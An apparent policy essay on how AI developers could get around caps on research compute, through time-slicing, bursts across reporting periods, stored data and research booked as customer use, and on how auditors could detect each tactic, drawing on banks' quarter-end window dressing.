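Memory limits switching even when the chips are identical. Training has to store both the parameters and the corrections to them, so a model may need several times as many chips for training as for inference. Fast switching also needs a lot of ordinary memory in the server. In Ant Group's test, copies of two models and space for saved requests took up about 1.5 of the server's 2 terabytes, so a developer could not keep every model it might want ready on every server.

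Promises about response times limit how many chips a developer can lend at short notice. When Gao and colleagues used ordinary switching instead of their shared design, the slowest 1% of customers waited at least 1.17 seconds for the first token from the smaller model, against a target of half a second. In Ant Group's simulation, if no more than 1% of a model's requests may wait for a restart, only 15% of the chips' time can go to other work, even with a five-second restart.

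These promises are less of an obstacle to a planned diversion. A developer that knows when demand will fall can move chips in advance and keep some in reserve for a sudden rise. It can also choose to serve customers more slowly. Anthropic kept growing despite its outages in early 2026.

The network is a harder limit, at least for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. NVIDIA explains that the chips in such a run must exchange data at every layer of the model in every training step. Small delays add up until adding chips no longer makes the run faster. The run needs very fast connections within groups of chips and fast links between the groups. Serving chips can work well without such a network, because separate copies of a model do not need to exchange results. A developer may have tens of thousands of idle serving chips that are too scattered or too poorly connected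 for one large run.

Distance matters less for rollouts. Lyra lends servers only within one data centre, but ROSE can use serving chips in another. The 21-second transfer used a link of 200 gigabits per second, and at one gigabit per second it still took only 89 seconds. If transfer time grew in proportion to model size, sending a trillion-parameter model's changes would take about 11 minutes over the faster link. That would be slow for frequent updates, but a large developer could probably afford faster links.

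Contracts can prevent a chip owner from moving chips to its own research. The Next Web reports that Google agreed to provide Anthropic with five gigawatts of TPU capacity over five years, and that Meta has its own agreement. Google cannot take back the contracted chips for its own research at will, but Anthropic can choose how to use its share, and has described Google's TPUs as central to both training and serving.

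Security concerns could deter a developer from moving unreleased models to customer-facing servers. These servers accept outside requests, and every extra copy of a model is another that someone could steal. Fast switching adds to the risk because a copy of the unreleased model stays in the server's ordinary memory while customers use the chips. If the servers ran rollouts, the developer would also have to send them the newest parameters after every update. It is uncertain how strongly these risks would deter a developer. A company that already protects its released models well on the same servers might accept them, especially if a tight cap made extra research very valuable.

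### Which research can move at once

How fast a chip can move between serving and research depends more on the kind of research than on the chip. The times below combine the measurements above, except for the large training run, where the time is a rough judgement.

| Research | What has to change | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and data generation with a released model | Who sends the request | None |
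| Agents, tests and rollouts with an unreleased model | The model on the chips | Seconds with a prepared copy, minutes without one |
| Small training experiments | The software, and sometimes the connections between a few servers | Minutes |
| A large training run | Thousands of well-connected chips have to be free together | Hours or longer, and impossible on many serving chips |

A large run takes the longest to start, mainly because it must wait for enough suitable chips. Even at ByteDance, where most jobs were far smaller, one training job in twenty waited nearly three hours or longer to start. A developer could shorten the wait by reserving chips in advance, but it would then have to take them out of customer service for the whole run. Because such a run may last for weeks, it would have to stop every morning to use only the hours when customer demand is low.

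Serving chips can still speed up a large run without joining it. A research cluster also runs agents, tests and rollouts, and moving these to the serving chips frees the cluster for training. In the earlier example of a 5% cap, agents used 30,000 of the 50,000 chips allowed for capabilities research. If the agents sent their requests to the customer-facing model instead, they would account for about 4% of the work done by the 700,000 serving chips. The number of chips left for experiments and training would rise from 20,000 to 50,000. An auditor who inspected only the research cluster would still find 50,000 chips, which is within the cap.

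## Moving research within and across reporting periods

An auditor who examines every chip can still miss most of the research by looking at the wrong time. Time-slicing is alternating the same chips between serving and research within one reporting period. Developers have good reasons to do this, and DeepSeek did it by running research at night. Time-slicing breaches no cap if the research total includes every hour of research, but it becomes diversion when the measurement method leaves some of those hours out.

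### Four ways to measure the same research

Suppose a developer has a million identical chips, a 5% research cap and a 90-day reporting period. Its chips can supply 2.16 billion chip-hours, so research may use 108 million. The developer openly runs research on 50,000 chips around the clock, which uses the whole allowance. Between midnight and 6 a.m., it also runs research on 200,000 chips that serve customers during the day. This adds another 108 million chip-hours over the period, so research uses 10% of the compute, twice the cap.

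| How the auditor measures | Result | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One reading at noon on a known date | 5% | All the night-time research |
| Readings at random times | 25% in about a quarter of the readings, 5% in the rest | Short diversions, if there are few readings |
| Peak rate | 25% | How long the peak lasted |
| Running total | 216 million chip-hours, or 10% | When the research ran |

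Time-slicing completely defeats a reading on a known date, because the developer can switch the chips back to serving customers beforehand. Many chips can switch within seconds or minutes, so even an hour's notice of a surprise inspection would give the developer time to do this.

Random readings are harder to avoid. If a diversion runs for a fraction *d* of the time, a single reading misses it with probability 1 − *d*. The probability that *n* independent readings all miss it is

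(1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>

In the example, the night-time research runs for a quarter of the time, so the probability that ten readings all miss it is 0.75<sup>10</sup>, or 5.6%. This assumes that the auditor recognises the research whenever a reading coincides with it, and that the developer cannot react to a reading. The auditor could prevent a reaction by examining the records for random moments in the past, if the developer could not alter those records afterwards.

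Random readings are better for detecting a diversion than for measuring it. To estimate the 10% average to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 1,150 readings over the 90 days, or about 13 a day. At that rate, a continuous record would probably be simpler.

A limit on the peak rate would also catch the night-time research, because squeezing work into fewer hours raises the peak. But the auditor would get the same 25% whether a developer ran research at that rate for one night or for all 90 days. The peak also depends on the length of time over which the auditor averages. If the auditor averaged over whole days, the peak in the example would be only 10%.

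*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) draws a similar distinction for customers of cloud companies. A limit on the size of a training run concerns the work a customer does over a period, while a limit on how many chips a customer may rent concerns the capacity available at a given moment. A research cap limits work over a period, so a running total is the natural measure. Timing cannot change a complete total, since 200,000 chips running research for six hours use 1.2 million chip-hours at any time of day.

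### Banks at the end of the quarter

Banking provides unusually good evidence of how companies respond to being measured on a known date. International rules require banks to have a leverage ratio of at least 3%. This ratio is a bank's capital, the part of its funding that can absorb losses, divided by its total exposure, which is roughly the size of its balance sheet. A bank can raise the ratio by adding capital or shrinking its balance sheet. Euro-area banks had to meet the requirement on the last day of each quarter, while American banks had to meet it on average over the quarter.

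Banks can shrink their balance sheets quickly by cutting back on repos. In a repo, a bank sells securities and agrees to buy them back, often the next day. This is in effect a short loan secured by the securities, and the borrowed cash adds to the bank's balance sheet. A bank can let its repos end just before the reporting date and start new ones just after.

*Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, by Bassi, Behn and colleagues, examines the daily repo positions of 36 large euro-area banks from September 2016 to June 2021. The banks reduced the repos on their balance sheets by about 12.5%, or €66 billion, before the end of a quarter. They reduced them by 25%, or €132 billion, before the end of a year, when regulators also measure how important each bank is to the financial system.

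The pattern fits the reporting rule closely, since repos of each length began to fall at about the point when a new contract would still be open on the reporting date. Two-week repos began to fall ten or eleven trading days before that date, one-week repos five or six days before, and overnight repos only in the last two days. Banks with lower leverage ratios, which were closer to the minimum, cut their repos by €1.7 billion more at a quarter-end than banks with higher ratios. This suggests that developers would also have a stronger reason to exploit a known reporting date under a tight research cap than under a loose one.

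Using averages weakened the effect. In *The financial sector* (2018), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, compared banks from several countries. It found that major euro-area banks' year-end reduction in dollar repos grew from about $35 billion to over $145 billion after they began to disclose their leverage ratios in 2015. The swings were smaller at British and American banks, which used averages. The BIS warned that banks reporting quarter-end figures might meet the leverage requirement only four times a year.

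A British rule change gives a more direct test. In January 2017, the largest UK-regulated banks had to start averaging their balance sheets over every day instead of using monthly figures. In *Repo Market Functioning*, Kotidis and van Horen (2018) compared the four affected dealers in government-bond repos with twelve unaffected dealers. After the change, the affected dealers accepted 27% less repo from their clients, while the others accepted 14% more. The 27% fall shows that daily measurement made an unchanged 3% requirement considerably tighter, though it does not measure earlier quarter-end adjustments.

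Much of the burden fell on small clients, since the affected dealers mostly kept their larger and more valuable customers. The other dealers raised their share of small clients' business from 39% to 49%. Tighter measurement therefore moved some activity to companies outside the rule, and a compute cap could do the same.

Regulators took years to respond fully. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, called the practice unacceptable in its 2018 *Statement on leverage ratio window-dressing behaviour* and told banks to stop making trades solely to improve the ratio on reporting days. It also suggested more frequent reports and inspections of what banks do between reporting dates. In June 2019 the committee required banks to disclose daily averages for repos and similar trades alongside the quarter-end figures, according to Central Banking's *Basel Committee overhauls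 leverage ratio to tackle ‘window dressing’*. Large banks in the European Union now report both quarterly averages and daily amounts, according to the European Central Bank (ECB) blog. In December 2023 ECB supervisors also imposed extra capital requirements tied to the leverage ratio.

The separate measure of a bank's importance to the financial system has been slower to change. The Basel Committee consulted on replacing its year-end figures with averages over the year, Finadium reports, but still used year-end figures for its 2025 assessment.

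Outsiders can measure what banks do because every repo has a counterparty that records the same trade, and because repo rates fall visibly at quarter-ends. A developer that moves chips between its own uses has no counterparty, so a similar pattern could go unnoticed for longer. An auditor may also have to decide whether a computing job is research, whereas everyone agrees on what a repo is.

The most important difference is that research accumulates. A balance sheet is an amount at one moment, so a bank that shrinks for a day really is smaller that day, but a developer that stops research for a day keeps every model it has already trained. A reading on a known date is therefore an even worse measure of research than of leverage.

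### What makes a total complete

A running total works against time-slicing only if it covers every chip for every hour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator declares what its chips did and inspectors verify the declarations, partly by rerunning some of the work. The inspectors then compare the total declared work with the most the chips could have done. If the difference is small, the chips cannot also have done much forbidden work.

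The number of unexplained chip-hours has to be small relative to the research cap, not just relative to the fleet's total. If the developer's records accounted for 95% of its 2.16 billion chip-hours, the missing 5% would be 108 million, as much as the entire cap.

Idle chips are therefore a weak point. Larsen and Dean would have developers estimate the compute lost to spare servers, breakdowns and new equipment not yet in use. In their example, this is 7%, more than the AI Futures Project would allow for capabilities research. An auditor would need evidence that these chips were idle, such as maintenance records or power measurements. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes "guarantee processors" that would produce receipts for the work AI chips do and could also confirm that a chip was idle or offline.

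Counting chip-hours instead of arithmetic operations avoids another gap. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a developer might correctly report a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. An auditor counting operations would find a third of the work unexplained, even though the developer had hidden nothing. This would not happen with chip-hours, because the record already includes the time spent on repeated calculations.

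If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company's bill provides an independent figure for chip-hours. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that the cloud company add up the hours used by each customer's jobs and compare the sum with the hours it billed. For chips the developer owns, the auditor can multiply the number of chips by the hours in the period.

Counting chip-hours should require little new technology, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). A complete total means that the timing of research no longer matters, but determining whether chip-hours were used for research or customer service is harder than counting them.

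### How long a burst can last

Even a perfect total leaves the developer free to decide when to do its research within the period. Let *c* be the cap, *T* the length of the period in days, and *f* the share of its fleet that the developer can put on research at one time. If *f* is larger than *c*, the developer can run research at that higher rate until it has used its allowance, which takes

*cT*/*f* days

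With a cap of 5%, a period of 90 days and a movable share of 20%, the burst lasts 22.5 days. A developer with a million chips would use 200,000 of them for capabilities research during the burst, do none for the other 67.5 days, and correctly report 5% for the period.

The burst could also comply with a 70% serving floor. If the extra chips came from customer serving, serving's share would fall to 55% during the burst. Research would then need no chips, so serving's share could rise to 75%, bringing the average to exactly 70%. Customers might notice slower answers or stricter usage limits during the three-week burst.

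A developer can make the burst last twice as long by running it across the boundary between two reporting periods. It saves the first period's allowance for the last 22.5 days of that period, then spends the second period's allowance in the first 22.5 days of the next. Research then runs at 20% for 45 days in a row, and both reports still show 5%. The table compares reporting periods of other lengths at the same cap and movable share, including the half-year between the cloud companies' reports in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

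| Reporting period | Longest burst within one period | Longest burst across a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 3.5 days | 7 days |
| 90 days | 22.5 days | 45 days |
| Half a year | 46 days | 91 days |

The movable share depends on the type of research, and 20% may be too low for agents and rollouts but too high for a single large training run. If a developer could save unused allowance for a whole year, it could run research at 20% for 91 days even with a two-week reporting period.

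### Removing the boundary

A rolling window stops a developer from running two bursts back to back, because the cap applies to every 90-day span, whichever day it starts on. Each day, the developer adds the latest day's research to the total and drops the day that is now more than 90 days old. A burst of 22.5 days uses the whole allowance, and the developer gets none back until the first day of the burst drops out of the total. The next burst can therefore start no sooner than 90 days after the last one started.

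The rolling window has to move in small steps. If the developer recalculated the 90-day total only every two weeks, some 90-day spans could still contain 31% more research than the cap allows. With daily recalculation, the excess would be about 2%. Daily totals are easy to calculate from a log of each job's start and end times, so a rolling window would take little more work than a fixed period. But it would not shorten a single burst of research, which could still last 22.5 days.

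### Whether a burst matters

A burst would do no harm if only the amount of research mattered. Using 200,000 chips for 22.5 days provides as much compute as using 50,000 chips for 90 days. The developer could finish a training run on day 23 instead of day 90, but it would then have no research compute left to build on the result until the next period. Its average pace would stay about the same. It might fall, because experiments often depend on earlier results and gain less from running all at once.

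A developer gains more by carrying a run across the boundary between reporting periods, because it can put two periods' allowance into that run. But doubling a run's compute may achieve only part of a step in capability, if ChinaTalk is right about how steeply the compute needed for each step rises.

The stronger objection is that a burst leaves others less time to react, and the AI Futures Project counts extra time for society among the main benefits of pacing. In the 45-day example, the first report would come out halfway through the burst and look ordinary. The burst would end 67.5 days before the second period did, so governments and outside researchers who relied on the reports might not learn of it until more than two months after it ended. With two-week periods, the equivalent delay is 10.5 days.

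How much the delay matters depends on how fast AI is improving. For illustration, the AI Futures Project assumes that, at full speed, it would take 1.5 years to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. A 45-day burst is about a twelfth of those 1.5 years, and with a yearly reporting period, a burst across the boundary could last half a year, or a third of them. Progress during the burst would be slower than full speed, because the developer would use only a fifth of its compute for research. Still, reporting yearly totals would be much too slow for such a transition, while a burst of a few days would probably make little difference.

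### Choosing the interval

Honest research is uneven too, so applying the cap over a very short period could force developers to make their training runs smaller or slower, even if their total research stayed within the limit. Suppose a training run needs 10% of a developer's chips for a month. It would break a 5% cap that applies to each two-week period, but it would fit easily under a 5% cap that applies over 90 days, which allows research at 10% for 45 days.

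Two limits together would work better than one. A regulator could limit research to an average of 5% over any 90 days and 10% over any two weeks. The month-long training run would comply with both, but research at 20% could last only seven days at a time instead of 22.5. The numbers would depend on how much developers' research use normally varies, and there is little public data on that.

The interval between reports does not have to match the period over which the cap applies. A developer could log its jobs continuously, apply the cap over 90 days and publish its totals every two weeks, as Larsen and Dean suggest. With frequent publication, outsiders would learn of a burst sooner, but the developer could still spread its research just as unevenly over the 90 days. An auditor with continuous access to the log could notice the burst even earlier.

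### Before the cap starts and after it ends

Changing the length of the reporting period doesn't address work that a developer does before the cap takes effect, such as generating training data to store for later. Suppose the developer with a million chips puts 200,000 of them on this work for the last 30 days before a 5% cap begins. That provides 144 million chip-hours, as much as the cap would allow for all capabilities research over the following 120 days. If the law gave six months' notice, and the developer used 200,000 chips this way throughout, it could store data made with almost two years' worth of the allowance.

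These figures are an upper limit on the benefit, because stored data loses value. Rollouts are most useful for training the model that produced them, or a very similar one. Solved problems and filtered text would probably stay useful longer. The developer would also have to guess what data its future models will need.

Rules for counting the compute behind a single model suggest a remedy. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute that a project used on the way to the final system. By that principle, the compute used to generate data before the cap would count toward a model trained on that data later. A budget for a whole developer could count those chip-hours when the developer first used the data, much as a business counts the cost of its opening stock when it sells the goods. If the developer used a third of the stored data in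 the first 90 days, 48 million chip-hours would count against its allowance of 108 million, leaving 60 million for new research.

This requires an opening inventory of the datasets, rollouts and partly trained models that the developer holds on the day the cap starts. Each entry would need a date, a size, the chip-hours used to produce it, and a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes. Larsen and Dean's proposed log would list the datasets each research job uses. An auditor could then look for data that was neither in the inventory nor produced by a logged job.

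The inventory would catch a large stock that the developer used openly but had never declared. It would be less effective if the training records were wrong, because methods for checking which data trained a model still need research, according to Scher. It also could not usefully measure knowledge. If the developer spent the months before the cap finding out which of its ideas work, its staff would keep the advantage of knowing this, and no later job would have to load that knowledge from a disk.

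Developers could also move compute into research when a cap ends. The AI Futures Project warns that if an international agreement collapsed, developers could have a lot of compute they had not been using for capabilities research, which could make progress very fast. It is less concerned about limits within one country, which it expects to end sooner. A planned increase in the cap over several periods would make the jump in research compute smaller, but it would not help if the agreement ended suddenly.

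## Research recorded as customer use

The amount of compute counted as research depends on how the developer's records label each use. If research is labeled as customer use, the research figure is too low, but the total is still correct.

### How a request gets its label

Every request to a model arrives with a credential. A program sends an API key, which is a secret string the developer issued to an account, while an app sends proof that its user has logged in. The serving software looks up the account, checks what the account may use and runs the model. It then counts the tokens and passes the count to the billing system, which charges the account.

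Somebody chooses the label "customer" when an account opens, and the software copies it to every later request from that account. In the sample log that Larsen and Dean propose, the entries for customer serving have an ordinary API key or a login, while the entry for internal use has a key with an internal prefix. The log also gives the chip type, the time, the model and the number of tokens, but not the purpose of the request. If someone asks the model to find a mistake in a training program, the entry looks the same whether that person works for a start-up or for one of the developer's contractors. To tell these cases apart, an auditor would have to read the request or find out what happened to the answer.

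One account can also cover several kinds of work. A contractor with ten clients, one of them the developer, might keep all ten in one account. OpenAI lets a customer divide its account into projects, each with its own data settings. A rule could require a separate project and API key for anything a customer does on the developer's behalf. Those chip-hours would then appear separately in the log without anyone reading a prompt, as long as the contractor used the right key.

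### Staff who use the commercial product

Larsen and Dean give Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as an example of customer serving and list internal coding agents under internal use, but these may be the same program. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that many of the leading developers' recent products automate software engineering, a key part of AI research. A developer's engineers have good reason to use what their company sells, and doing so helps them find its faults.

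Staff may use the product for anything the budget allows, as long as the use is recorded as internal. It is a breach when an engineer works on the next model through an ordinary commercial subscription and the work is logged as serving customers. This could easily happen by accident. An auditor would see a company email address, and either no payment or a payment by the developer to itself. Research agents would leave further evidence, because Larsen and Dean's log links each research job to the agent that started it. If that agent ran under a customer's key, the entry for either the job or the agent is mislabeled.

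The simplest rule is that staff never count as customers. But under the 70/25/5 proposal, everything except customer serving and published safety research has to fit into the remaining 5%, which would include lawyers using the model to check contracts and accountants using it to prepare budgets. A serving floor therefore needs a small allowance for office use. Without one, the developer has a reason to record that use as something else.

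### A contractor's account

The holder of a nominal customer account is a separate firm, perhaps a contractor or a company on friendly terms with the developer. If the firm uses the model to run experiments or write training code at the developer's direction, that use is the developer's research. If it uses the model to write software for other clients, or to build the developer a new website, that is genuine customer use.

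The paperwork looks normal in either case, with a contract, invoices and payments that match the recorded use. An auditor can learn more from the developer's own purchases, by comparing its customers with its suppliers and asking about any firm that appears on both lists, starting with those whose contracts mention research, engineering or data.

About 250 organisations spend at least $10 million a year with Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, and an auditor could examine all of their accounts one by one. At the rough average of $11 of revenue per chip-hour estimated earlier, $10 million pays for about 100 chips running all year. A developer with a million chips and a 5% cap would need almost 50 accounts below $10 million to place an extra tenth of its allowance, or 5,000 chips' worth of research, in them. A firm with a large discount could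 use far more chips for the same money, so the auditor should rank accounts by chip-hours rather than revenue.

### Customer traffic that becomes training data

A developer may also train on real exchanges with paying customers. OpenAI lets users opt out of this use of their conversations, but since March 2023 it has trained on API data only if the customer chooses to share it.

Both arrangements are legitimate when users know about them, but a compute budget must specify how to treat the result. Some customer sessions are close substitutes for rollouts. When a customer asks an agent to repair a program and then accepts or rejects the repair, the developer gets a graded attempt that it would otherwise have used research compute to produce.

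An auditor would find nothing wrong in the serving records, because the request was genuine when it arrived. It becomes part of research only when a training job reads it, perhaps months later and after the developer has reported on that period. The evidence is in the list of datasets that the training job used.

### Data that a customer sells back

An outside firm can also generate data with the developer's model, then grade the data and sell it to the developer. Suppose the firm pays $10 million to use the model, which buys about 0.9 million chip-hours at the same average price. It has the model attempt thousands of programming problems, keeps the solutions that pass its tests and sells them to the developer for $12 million.

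The developer's books now contain $10 million of revenue, 0.9 million chip-hours of customer serving and a $12 million purchase of data. These entries are all accurate, but the developer's own chips produced rollouts for its own training, and the chip-hours count toward the serving floor instead of the research cap. Beyond the cost of running the chips, the arrangement cost the developer $2 million, or about $2.20 per chip-hour, which is cheap if a tight cap makes extra research as valuable as the earlier estimates suggest.

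Buying data is ordinary business, and the firm may have added a lot of its own work, such as original problems or experts' judgements. It may also generate data that it uses to test its own products and never sells. The developer breaches the budget only if it counts the compute used to produce the purchased data as customer use. An auditor would see payments in both directions between the developer and the firm, and a delivery of files after a period of heavy use.

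### Four tests of a real customer

An auditor can start by asking who pays for an account and whether the price is normal. Published prices help, though genuine customers often pay less. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the base price of Claude Fable 5.1 as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. With that release, Anthropic cut by 75% the charge for information the model has already processed, so a long-running agent may pay much less per token than a customer with short, unrelated questions. Subscribers could also use the earlier Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

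Free research credits are harder to judge. A university laboratory that receives them pays nothing, but it is still a real outside user if it chooses its own questions and keeps or publishes its results. If it runs experiments that the developer chose and sends back the results, the credits are research funding and the compute should count toward the cap. A free consumer service can raise the same doubt, since users who let the developer train on their conversations are arguably giving it data in exchange for the service. An unusual price is therefore a reason to look into an account, though a normal one is only weak evidence that the account is genuine.

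Disqualifying every customer that receives money from the developer would also exclude many innocent companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three sell computing power to Anthropic, compete with it and resell Claude, the Hindustan Times reports, and Amazon and Google are also investors. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft on cloud computing. The auditor has to ask what the developer bought, because payments for data, experiments or training software may be a concern, while payments for electricity and chips are not.

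American accounting rules are a partial precedent. A company that pays its own customer must deduct the payment from its revenue, unless it receives a distinct good or service worth the money. If a firm sells useful data back to the developer at a fair price, the developer's payment meets this exception. The developer can then count the firm's $10 million as revenue, even though the chip-hours behind it were research. A compute budget therefore needs a stricter rule.

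The destination of the outputs is closest to what the budget is meant to control. If the customer keeps the answers or uses them in its own business, the developer has sold a service. This should hold even if the developer gets something small back, such as a bug report. The test is less helpful with engineers who improve both the product and the model. An engineer who makes the model run faster reduces the compute needed both to serve customers and to produce rollouts. The outputs plainly stay with the developer, so the work is internal, and it counts as research under Larsen and Dean's broad definition of capabilities research. That definition is easier to apply than splitting each project by purpose, though it would put a lot of product engineering under the cap.

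Auditors should also look closely at any account with access to a model that is not on public sale, because ordinary customers cannot buy such access. However, some restricted models do have customers. Axios reports that Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 generally but limits Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, who are otherwise like any other customers. An auditor could accept restricted sales as customer use if the developer published its conditions for access and firms with no other ties to the developer could meet them.

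The table applies the tests to the four ways in which research can come under customer use.

| Test | Staff on a commercial login | Contractor's account | Traffic later used in training | Data sold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider pays a normal price | Fails | Can pass | Usually passes | Can pass |
| The developer buys no research from the user | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| The outputs do not go into the developer's research | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
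| The model is on public sale | Can pass | Can pass | Usually passes | Can pass |

Only the destination of the outputs identifies all of them. It is also the hardest thing to establish from billing records.

### What two bans would cost

The AI Futures Project would avoid much of this investigation by banning the two kinds of data. Developers would agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on customer data or anything else they keep from serving customers. The group thinks that if penalties were harsh, interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to verify compliance. It would still prefer auditors with as much access as a privileged employee.

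The group does not estimate the burden of these rules, which would vary between businesses. A ban on training with customer data would change little for OpenAI's API, where customers already have to opt in. Anthropic also does not train on the traffic it retains for safety monitoring of Fable 5, according to Forrester. Developers of consumer products would lose more, because their users provide a constant supply of real questions and failures. A developer could replace some of this with generated data, but generating it would use research compute. Under a 5% cap, that would displace other research, so the developer would lose much more than the price of the chip-hours.

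Taken literally, the ban would also stop some useful work. A developer could not train its misuse detectors on the misuse it had seen. It also could not offer fine-tuning, in which a customer pays to have a model adjusted with the customer's own data. Exceptions for both seem reasonable if the resulting parameters stay out of the developer's general models.

The burden of the ban on buying AI-generated data is harder to estimate, because it is unclear how much data the ban would cover. Chan and colleagues cite figures showing that 47% of software developers use AI tools daily and that AI generates half of the new code at Google. A contractor who writes programming problems for training probably uses such tools too. A strict ban could exclude much of the programming data on the market, including work whose value came mostly from human experts. Under a looser ban, limited to data that AI mainly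 produced, buyers and sellers would argue about what "mainly" means. Neither version covers data that a customer publishes and the developer collects for free along with the rest of the web.

### Reporting instead of banning

Larsen and Dean would allow training on customer traffic but have it reported separately. A field in their log marks each exchange that feeds into training, including those the developer paraphrases first. In their example, ordinary customer serving takes 19% of compute, customer use that feeds training takes 2%, and capabilities research takes 64%. Elsewhere they give 66% for capabilities research, which is the sum of the 64% and the 2%, so they apparently intend to count traffic used in training as capabilities research.

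If customer traffic used for training counts toward the research cap, then under a tight cap it matters less whether the rules ban this training or only require developers to report it. A developer with 70% of its compute in customer serving and a 5% research cap would use its whole allowance by training on one-fourteenth of its customer traffic. With 51% in serving and a 20% cap, it could train on up to 39%, but would have nothing left for other research. If the developer only had to report the share it trained on, it could train on all of its traffic without breaching a limit.

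If these chip-hours were not counted as research, a developer could design free services mainly to collect training data. Counting all of them may seem harsh, though, because customers did receive the answers and the developer would have served those customers anyway. The chip-hours are also a poor measure of what the developer gained. A regulator could compromise by counting a fixed fraction, but there is no obvious basis for choosing one.

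Filtering also makes research use harder to measure. Suppose a developer with 700,000 serving chips searches all its customer traffic and trains on the best 1%. If only the exchanges it keeps count as research, they amount to 7,000 chips' worth of work, or 14% of a 50,000-chip research allowance. But the developer needed all the traffic to find that 1%. Unless the rule states which exchanges count, two honest developers could report very different figures for the same practice.

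The rule also has to cover timing. If a developer trains in September on conversations from January, the January report is already public. The developer could correct that report or count the chip-hours in September. Counting them when the data is first used in training is simpler and matches the treatment suggested earlier for data stored before the cap began.

The main advantage of reporting is that a developer can keep using valuable data while outsiders see how much it uses. Its main weakness is that the developer fills in the field itself. An auditor can compare the field with the datasets listed for each training job, but paraphrased text no longer matches the original, so the auditor must also trace the job that paraphrased it. A ban is easier to check because any amount of customer data in a training set would be a violation. Data from outside suppliers needs separate treatment, since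 an auditor cannot tell from the serving log alone whether a customer later sold its outputs back to the developer. Larsen and Dean worry about this external compute and want developers to state explicitly in their reports that they do not use it.

### When the developer keeps no content

Zero data retention removes the most direct evidence of how customers use a model. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible API customers that the company will not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, and that its staff cannot review them. Larsen and Dean's log would keep transcripts only for requests not covered by such contracts, so the auditor would have no transcripts to read for the covered accounts.

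Zero retention prevents a developer from training on customer conversations if it really deletes them. But the customer still has the answers, and a contractor or data supplier can send them back to the developer. The developer's records will not contain the text that would show where those answers came from.

Auditors can check that a provider deletes customers' data without reading the data. In November 2026 Vercel, a cloud company, introduced a label for model providers whose zero-retention claims pass an independent inspection. A security firm examines the provider's code and infrastructure, tests how it handles live traffic and publishes the findings (Lagonsin, 2026, *Vercel adds audited ZDR label for AI model providers*). A similar inspection could confirm that a developer's zero-retention traffic never reaches its training data, but it would not reveal whom a customer works for.

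Events in 2026 suggest that customers would resist if a regulator required developers to keep all traffic. Forrester reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it required 30-day retention of all traffic, even from customers with earlier zero-retention agreements. The policy was meant to detect misuse. The Stack reports that it put off some business customers, and thezvi lists it among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. He also mentions unpopular models and stronger competition, so the effect of the retention policy alone is unknown.

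By September Anthropic had announced a replacement. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Until it is ready, eligible customers can have zero retention, but only for their own internal business applications. A firm that generates data for sale seems not to qualify. OpenAI's similar system sends OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert, and its staff never see the content.

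An auditor could adapt this kind of automated review to report only the share of an account's requests that concerned AI research. The figure would need careful interpretation, since many genuine customers also build AI models. Another problem arises if the customer holds the data and decides how long to keep it, because the firm that the auditor suspects then controls the evidence about a nominal account.

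Some information is kept under any of these arrangements. OpenAI distinguishes customer content from system data, which includes account details, usage statistics and billing records. Zero retention does not cover every service, and OpenAI may keep the content of batch jobs, fine-tuning jobs and uploaded files until the customer deletes them. Larsen and Dean's log would still keep all its other fields for a request without a transcript.

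An auditor could use such metadata to choose which accounts to investigate, such as those whose use rises and falls with the developer's training runs, or those that send thousands of prompts of the same length within minutes, as a firm producing rollouts might. Neither pattern proves that an account is doing the developer's research. A bank that checks documents overnight sends similar bursts, and a start-up may be producing rollouts for its own model.

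Financial auditors often write to a company's customers to confirm what the company has recorded about them, and a compute auditor could do the same with the largest accounts. Each customer would state who commissioned the work, who received the outputs and whether the developer paid for any of it. A bank or hospital could answer these questions without disclosing any prompts.

Customers might not reply, however. A US rule on rented chips, issued in November 2026, addresses a similar problem. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that the rule restricts the supply of chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. The rule also covers intermediaries that knowingly serve such companies, and it takes into account the companies' ultimate parents. Ownership matters for a developer's affiliates too. If a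 data centre does not answer questions about its customers, the government treats it as potentially in violation. A compute budget could similarly count a large account's chip-hours as research until the customer replied. The rule is too new to show whether this works, and ChinaTalk doubts that the government will enforce it.

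## Research run by affiliates, partners and outside suppliers

When a contractor does research for a developer through a customer account, the developer's log records the chip-hours as customer service instead of research. The log may not record them at all if the research runs on another company's chips. A compute budget therefore has to specify whose chip-hours count toward a developer's total.

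### Chips owned, chips used and results received

A budget could cover the chips that a developer owns, the chips it uses, or all chips whose results it receives, whoever runs them.

Ownership is the easiest of these to check, because chips are physical and their purchases are recorded. But Epoch AI notes that cloud partners own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. If only owned chips counted, both companies could truthfully report almost no research compute, however much they used.

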